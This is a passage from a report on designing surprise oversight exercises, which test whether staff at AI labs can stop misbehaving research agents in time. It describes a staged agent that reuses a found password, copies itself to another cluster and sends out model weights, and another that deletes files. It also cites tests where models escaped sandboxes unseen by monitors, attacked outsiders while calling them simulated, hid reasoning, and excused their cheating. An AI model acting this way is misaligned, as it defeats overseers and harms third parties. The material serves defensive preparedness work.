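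Neither company seems to have published results from such exercises, so the public can't tell whether the drills took place or how they went. Anthropic's published study of approvals tested people outside the company, not the staff who would answer an alarm there. Publishing full scenarios would spoil them for reuse, but a company could report the number of drills, the share of staged failures that staff caught and the time taken to stop the agents without revealing how it staged the failures.

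OpenAI's newer 30-minute rule for severe alerts is more useful to an examiner than a general promise of readiness, because the examiner can time responders to check whether they followed it.

### What outside experts want added

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study published a year before the OpenAI incident, recommended that AI developers set out clear escalation protocols and hold regular training exercises to ensure that they work. It also found that the industry's safety frameworks had no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Without such thresholds, an observer of an exercise can't judge whether an engineer was wrong to wait two hours before waking an executive.

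The severity scores in item 2.1 of the US guidance would help fill this gap, although the agencies list incident severity scoring as an area for future work. They also advise companies to work with independent auditors. According to Johnson, critics say that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on small research organisations such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why they don't use established security firms. In oversight exercises, security firms that have tested banks with live attacks know how to keep a control team secret and a drill safe, while research groups that regularly read agents' transcripts are better placed to stage convincing misbehaviour.

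In *Out of Bounds*, a commentary for the think tank CSIS, Mehta (2026) argues that the OpenAI incident exposed deep flaws in both the laboratories' security practices and the structures that oversee AI. The American document recommending such exercises is voluntary, which fits Mehta's criticism of oversight.

Another complaint, made in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026), is that the US guidance protects the wrong people and leaves victims dangerously exposed. The agencies do advise developers to give affected outsiders a way to report incidents, and one of the ten practices is to coordinate with affected parties. But these are tasks for the developer, and they help a victim only once it knows whose agents are attacking it, which Hugging Face at first did not.

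Victims of an attack by AI agents can't revoke the agents' permissions or shut down the model. They have to contain the intrusion on their own systems, which requires different skills and drills. Eddy (2026) reported in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* that CISA issued separate defensive guidance in early December for government agencies and critical infrastructure facing AI-driven attacks. A developer can rehearse its side with little effort by having an outsider send a few lines from an attack log to its reporting channel on a Sunday, then timing how long the message takes to reach someone who can stop the agents.

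## Designing a realistic exercise for frontier AI agents

The US guidance of October 2026 recommends drills but leaves companies to design them. The laboratory, staff and timings in the example exercise below are invented.

### One night at an invented laboratory

The laboratory runs 400 research agents overnight. They launch training experiments, read the results and decide what to try next. Two engineers are on call at home, one for the computing cluster and one for security.

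The organisers build a replica of the cluster with its own passwords and storage, and no connection to the internet or real work. On the night of the exercise, the login system sends the two engineers, and anyone they call in, to the replica. Their screens, alerts and stop button work as usual, but nothing they type can reach the real cluster. Of the 400 agents they see, 397 are replayed from recordings of ordinary nights and three are staged. Two other engineers quietly look after the real cluster.

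The control team has five members: a senior executive, the engineer who runs the replica, a security manager who would hear about any call to the police, the research lead whose experiments seem to be at risk, and an outside referee. The on-call engineers, their managers, and the colleagues they might wake don't know about the exercise. Neither does the duty director who can authorise a shutdown, because the exercise times her decision too.

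At an AI company, the control team should also keep the exercise plan where no agent can read it. Research agents may be able to search the company's documents and messages, and an engineer may ask one to help investigate an alert. If the agent finds the plan, it could tell her about the exercise.

| Start | What the staged agent does | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| 1:40 a.m. | Restarts a failed job sixty times, which wastes computing time but breaks no rule | Look into it and leave it running |
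| 2:10 a.m. | Finds a password in a shared folder and uses it to start copies of itself on a second cluster. At 2:30 the copies begin sending model weights to an outside address, which is a decoy | Pause the agent and its copies, then cancel the password |
| 3:30 a.m. | Deletes another team's saved experiments after someone asked it to free up storage | Stop it at once and restore the files |

The subtle failure comes before the obvious one because the engineers will be watching for another incident once they have dealt with the first. Only their first response will resemble how they would act on an ordinary night.

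The first alert arrives at 2:14. It is rated medium severity and shows only that network traffic has tripled. The job that keeps restarting could explain the increase, and an engineer who has already looked at that job may assume it does. Such alerts are common at a large developer. OpenAI reported about 1,000 moderately serious escalations from its monitoring of internal coding agents over five months, or almost seven a day.

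The critical tasks need precise limits, as in nuclear examinations:

- No copy of the 2:10 agent acts after 2:30.
- Within ten minutes of the stop command, an engineer confirms that no copy is running and that the password no longer works.
- The engineers stop the deletion before it reaches the backups.
- If anyone pauses the harmless agent, it is running again within 15 minutes.
- Nobody restarts the 2:10 agent before someone has found out how it got the password.

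Beforehand, engineers from another team try the tasks, knowing what is coming, to check that the limits are fair.

Any member of the control team can halt the exercise. They must halt it if the engineers covering the real cluster receive a serious alert, if staged activity appears outside the replica, or if the log contains an action that nobody staged. When they can't tell whether an action was staged, they treat it as real. They announce the halt by telephone as well as by message, because an agent with access to the messaging system could send a false message. If a participant is about to call the police or a customer, the security manager can step in without ending the exercise.

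### Adding up the minutes

Suppose the alert takes 4 minutes to appear after the 2:10 agent first uses the password. The engineer acknowledges it 6 minutes later and spends 15 minutes working out what is going on. The duty director takes 10 minutes to authorise a shutdown, and the shutdown takes 2. The agents stop after

4 + 6 + 15 + 10 + 2 = 37 minutes.

The weights started leaving at minute 20 and nobody can retrieve them, so the team acted 17 minutes too late. Yet none of the steps looks slow on its own. Six minutes is quick for someone who was asleep, and many people would need more than 15 to make sense of an unfamiliar log. A laboratory with a separate target for each step could meet all five targets and still lose the weights.

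| Change to the response | Agents stop after | Compared with the 20-minute limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37 minutes | 17 late |
| Shutdown is instant | 35 minutes | 15 late |
| Diagnosis takes 5 minutes | 27 minutes | 7 late |
| The engineer can authorise the shutdown herself | 27 minutes | 7 late |
| Both of the previous two changes | 17 minutes | 3 early |
| The engineer pauses the agents first and diagnoses afterwards | 12 minutes | 8 early |
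| Software pauses the agents when the alert fires | 6 minutes | 14 early |

Training the engineer to diagnose three times as fast would not be enough by itself. If she were allowed to pause the agents before she understood the problem, she could take up to 14 minutes to acknowledge the alert and still succeed. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts, an engineer who used all the time allowed would stop the agents at minute 36.

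Delays like these are a central concern of Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They applied accident-analysis methods from other industries to a generic AI developer reconstructed from public documents. They used one of these methods to find commands that are unsafe in context, including correct commands that come too late, such as an order to kill an AI instance after it has already done harm. The causes of lateness they identify include procedural delay, where someone recognises the need to act but the organisation takes too long to decide, and delayed feedback, where a warning sits in a queue. In the illustration, the director's 10 minutes are procedural delay and the monitor's 4 minutes are delayed feedback.

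The feedback delay may be much longer in practice. Carlucci and colleagues cite a 30-minute review delay in OpenAI's monitoring of internal coding agents, and descriptions from OpenAI and Anthropic of monitoring that reviews sessions after they end. With a 30-minute delay, the agents in the illustration would stop after 63 minutes, and even an automatic pause would come 12 minutes late, which no drill for engineers can fix. The descriptions date from 2025 and early 2026, so the speed of either company's monitoring may have changed since.

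The documents also mentioned a power to pause or restrict agents without saying who held it, although they did name an executive who could authorise temporary use before a full audit. Somebody inside each company may well have the power to pause agents, but if a laboratory planning an exercise can't name the person who authorises a shutdown, it has already found a fault.

### The price of pausing first

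If every alert paused all 400 agents for half an hour, each alert would lose 200 agent-hours. Three alerts a night would take up 600 of the 4,000 agent-hours in a ten-hour night, or 15%, and researchers would soon demand an end to the rule. Pausing only the suspect agent and those that share its passwords, say ten agents, would take up 15 agent-hours a night, or 0.4%. The narrow pause could miss other agents involved, as it would have in the attack on Hugging Face. A sensible rule would be to start with the narrow pause and widen it if the suspicious activity continues.

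*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of response to AI catastrophes. Circuit-breakers are automatic, prepared in advance and easy to reset, like the rules that halt trading when a stock market plunges. Escalatory measures need deliberate authorisation at each step. The paper recommends circuit-breakers for accidents and escalatory measures against an AI that is working to defeat its overseers.

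That division is hard to apply at 2:20 a.m., because the engineer can't yet tell whether she is dealing with an accident or an adversary. Since a pause is easy to undo, she can use the circuit-breaker in both cases and leave more drastic decisions to the director. Gruetzemacher also warns that lifting containment before removing the threat returns responders to where they started, as OpenAI found in July. The last critical task tests for this mistake.

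### Replay, script or live model

Organisers can simulate a misbehaving agent by replaying the log of a real one, writing a script for it to follow, or having a live model play the role.

| | Replayed log | Scripted agent | Live model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacts when someone intervenes | No | Only as the script allows | Yes |
| Gives every team the same test | Yes | Nearly | No |
| Misbehaves on schedule | Yes | Yes | Often not |
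| Does things the organisers didn't foresee | Only if the original agent did | No | Yes |
| Could cause real harm | Hardly | Hardly, if it can run only harmless commands | Yes, if it gets out of the replica |

A replay is enough for the 397 ordinary agents and the harmless one, since pausing them only means stopping the recording. The 2:10 agent needs a script with branches because it has to respond when somebody intervenes. For example, if the engineer pauses the original but not the copies, the copies keep running, and if she cancels the password but leaves the agent running, it looks for another. Writing a handful of branches takes a few days, and every team then faces the same scripted agent.

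A live model would be more realistic, but it may not misbehave as the exercise requires. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports how often Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped from a weak simulated sandbox. The model refused in 64% of runs, even though this was a pre-release version with its safeguards off. In 45% of the remaining runs, or about 16% of all runs, it escaped without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions. An organiser who woke two engineers and a director for an exercise with such a model would usually have no incident for them to respond to.

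AISI has developed a compromise for testing models, in which a live model takes over from a record of reasoning and actions that begin an act of sabotage. An exercise could similarly script the agent's actions up to the first alert, then have a live model respond to whatever the engineers did. If the model stopped or confessed, the script could take over again.

Using a live model also makes the exercise dangerous. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI responded after agents with internet access acted against real people during a test of their hacking skills. AISI paused its riskiest tests until it had tightened internet access, started monitoring runs as they happened and reconsidered how it designed the tests. Organisers should take the same precautions before they use a live model, so the exercise needs its own overseers.

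For most laboratories, a live model is more useful for writing scenarios than for acting them out. The organisers can run it in the sealed replica for a week, with nobody on call, and turn any surprising behaviour into a replay or a script.

### Agents that think they are in a test

AISI's incident involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, which tried to attack people unconnected with its task by tampering with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, though less markedly.

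If an exercise that tests people uses a live model, the model might recognise the test and behave well, which is the usual concern in model testing. A script avoids this problem because its misbehaviour is fixed in advance. A live model might also write that it seems to be in a simulation, which would reveal the exercise to the engineer reading its log.

The reverse mistake, taking a real incident for a simulation, matters more. An engineer who reads "these targets are simulated" in a real log may relax when she should be stopping the agent. A good script would therefore include that line and score whether she checks where the agent's commands are going. Järviniemi and colleagues give evaluators similar advice, recommending that they treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model treats its situation as a simulation.

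Asking the agent what it is doing may not help. When AISI questioned models that had cheated on tasks, they often described the cheating as allowed, perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules. The scripted agent should likewise have a plausible excuse ready. Carlucci and colleagues suggest that an agent's explanation can lead even a careful reviewer to confirm the stated purpose instead of judging the work independently. They inferred this from how code review works and did not measure it. An exercise could measure it by showing half the engineers the explanation first and the other half the commands first.

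### Diagnosis without readable reasoning

Engineers diagnosing a problem often read the reasoning that an agent writes as it works, but that record is becoming less useful. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected.

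One of those properties is a model's need to write its reasoning down. According to 凤凰网科技, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. For models that AISI had tested earlier, the limit was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models do this in ordinary use.

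OpenAI has seen the same trend and described a "substantial decrease" in monitorability from earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki (2026) expects written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models grow more capable, though the study relied on imperfect stand-ins for monitorability.

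A laboratory can measure how much its engineers depend on this reasoning by hiding it in a random half of the sessions. If diagnosis then takes 25 minutes instead of 15, the response time in the illustration grows from 37 minutes to 47. A team that pauses the agents first still stops them after 12 minutes, because it doesn't wait for a diagnosis.

Some incidents will not trigger an alert. In AISI's weakest sandbox, the share of attempted escapes that went unnoticed rose from under 15% for earlier models to 45% for Mythos 5.2, although the monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. Perhaps one exercise in four should therefore begin without an alert, and the first sign of trouble could be a colleague asking why her storage is full.

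### Keeping up with new models

A scenario can become outdated as soon as a developer replaces the model behind its agents. Carlucci and colleagues describe how the agents' behaviour changes at once, while the monitors still suit the old model. The engineers' sense of what is normal presumably does too. A laboratory should therefore run an exercise soon after each major change of model, using behaviour recorded from the new one.

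Controls also loosen gradually. Staff grant exceptions to permissions, delete alert rules that never seem to catch anything, and review more work in the same number of hours. Each change may be reasonable on its own, but they all come from the same pressures, and together they reduce safety. The replica should copy the permissions and alert rules in force that week rather than those in the written policy.

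Organisers can only script failures that somebody has imagined or seen. They can widen the range by using near misses, outside scenario writers and the week with a live model. Asking the laboratory's own agents to write the scenarios is riskier, since the agents may leave out failures they are bad at recognising. None of these methods shows how staff would handle a failure that nobody foresaw. The best available substitute is to test participants on a scenario unlike anything they have practised, as in the flight simulator studies.

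### Will anyone stop expensive work?

To test whether engineers will stop valuable work, the organisers need them to believe that stopping it would cause a loss. The replica can show an experiment with three weeks of progress and a deadline on Monday.

An engineer who waits to pause an agent may be reluctant to lose work or may doubt the evidence, and a single exercise can't show which. The organisers can distinguish the two by giving two groups of engineers the same evidence, but having a pause lose ten minutes of work for one group and three weeks for the other. If 90% of the first group pause within the limit and only 50% of the second do, the amount of work at stake is influencing them. About 20 people in each group would usually be enough to detect a difference that large, though few laboratories have 40 people on call. Each group should also see a harmless agent whose pause would lose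 three weeks of work, since some people pause everything.

The research lead on the control team adds social pressure by calling after the pause to ask for a restart. He should sound annoyed but make no threats, and explain the call as soon as the exercise ends.

How people treat the engineer after one exercise affects the next. If she pauses a harmless agent for good reasons and her manager complains about it for a week, her colleagues will learn to wait before pausing an agent. The executive on the control team should thank her in front of her colleagues.

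### Staff time and frequency

The figures below are rough guesses for one overnight exercise.

| Work | Staff hours |
|---|---|
| Writing and trying out the scenario | 60 |
| Control team of five, including the night itself | 70 |
| Two engineers covering the real cluster | 20 |
| Participants' time | 12 |
| Interviews and after-action review | 20 |
| Report and following up repairs | 40 |
| **Total** | **222** |

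Building the replica might take two engineers another four weeks, or 320 hours. Four exercises in the first year would then take about 1,200 hours, or two thirds of a full-time job. A company with hundreds of agents running every night can spare that much staff time.

No study shows how often to repeat such an exercise. Four a year is a reasonable start, with extra ones whenever the model or the rules on who may stop agents change. The stop button can also be tested monthly, which takes minutes and needs no secrecy. At four exercises a year, thirty clean results would take more than seven years, so the overnight exercises are for finding faults. Planted tests are a better way to estimate how often people miss things.

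### What to publish

Carlucci and colleagues recommend that developers publish summary figures and give the full data to an auditor in confidence, because details such as gaps in monitoring would help an attacker. One measure they propose is the time from alert to intervention. It is useful but incomplete, because it leaves out any delay before the alert. In the illustration it would be 33 minutes even if the alert had taken an hour to appear. The organisers of an exercise know when the misbehaviour began, so they can publish the full time from then to the intervention.

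The most informative figure is the share of staged incidents in which the agents stopped before the irreversible step. A company should also publish how many exercises were unannounced, how often staff stopped harmless agents, and which repairs are overdue. Its report should cover every exercise, because a company that ran ten and reported only the best three would look much safer than it is.

### Who could referee

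A laboratory that scores its own exercise has an interest in passing. A referee should approve the scoring rules in advance, choose the date, take the times from the original logs, and check who knew about the exercise beforehand. The referee needs access to the company's systems and enough independence to report a failure. Since the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have had outsiders who nearly meet both requirements.

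Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for embedding external evaluators in AI companies. Many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether monitors cover every use and how the company responds to worrying behaviour. An outsider who tests only the finished model sees none of these procedures.

Anthropic's arrangement is the more open of the two. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that a team from METR would have employee-like access and publish its assessments. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the team's six members have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto publication. It can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, and METR may say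 publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

METR has already shown that it will disagree with its host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed an early warning threshold. A companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic could redact anything non-public from it and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could still publish its main conclusions. The terms of an exercise should guarantee publication of the pass or fail result and the total time, neither of which would help a competitor build a better model.

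OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors, and includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the pilot looked much more restrictive.

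The pilots are also short and focus on models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people spending four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models undermine attempts to control them. OpenAI has agreed to let the team publicly explain the limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers six weeks spent reviewing the company's internal alignment evaluations. Neither plan includes testing the people on call, and six weeks is too short to see whether a company fixed the problems an exercise exposed.

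Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include independence and expertise in assessing models. A referee for an oversight exercise also needs to know how to observe people under pressure, as nuclear examiners do. The embedded evaluators could check that the staged agent behaves like a real one and that the logs are complete. Anyone who helps write a scenario shouldn't grade the exercise. Anthropic is also in early discussions with Hugging Face, which would be well qualified to play the role of an outside victim trying to reach someone at the laboratory on a Sunday.

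### What a small company could do instead

A ten-person company with one coding agent needs to know whether somebody can stop the agent, and it can find out in an afternoon without a replica cluster or a control team. One person gives the agent's account access to a copy of the database filled with invented records. At an unannounced time, she starts a script that uses the account to delete the records slowly. A colleague has to notice, use his phone to cut off the account's access and restore the records from a backup. Three people can run the exercise and discuss it afterwards in about ten staff hours. A similar exercise might have shown PocketOS that its agent could delete the backups too.

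The company can also work out its own version of the 37-minute sum. If the total is longer than the agent would need to do something irreversible, such as deleting everything in nine seconds, the simplest remedy is usually to remove the agent's permission to do it.

The length of the tasks a model can complete is a poor guide to how long it can work alone. Zhu and Cai explain that the usual benchmark measures how long a person would need for tasks the model completes half the time. A model with a one-day score may therefore fail half of its day-long jobs, and the score doesn't measure what damage it might do while working on them.

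Gaube and colleagues offer a template for recording who oversees a system, what they monitor and how they can intervene. They warn that oversight creates an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. In a small company, the person responsible is often whoever set up the agent, and intervening may require a password that only that person knows. The next exercise should therefore take place while that person is on holiday, to test whether anyone else can intervene.
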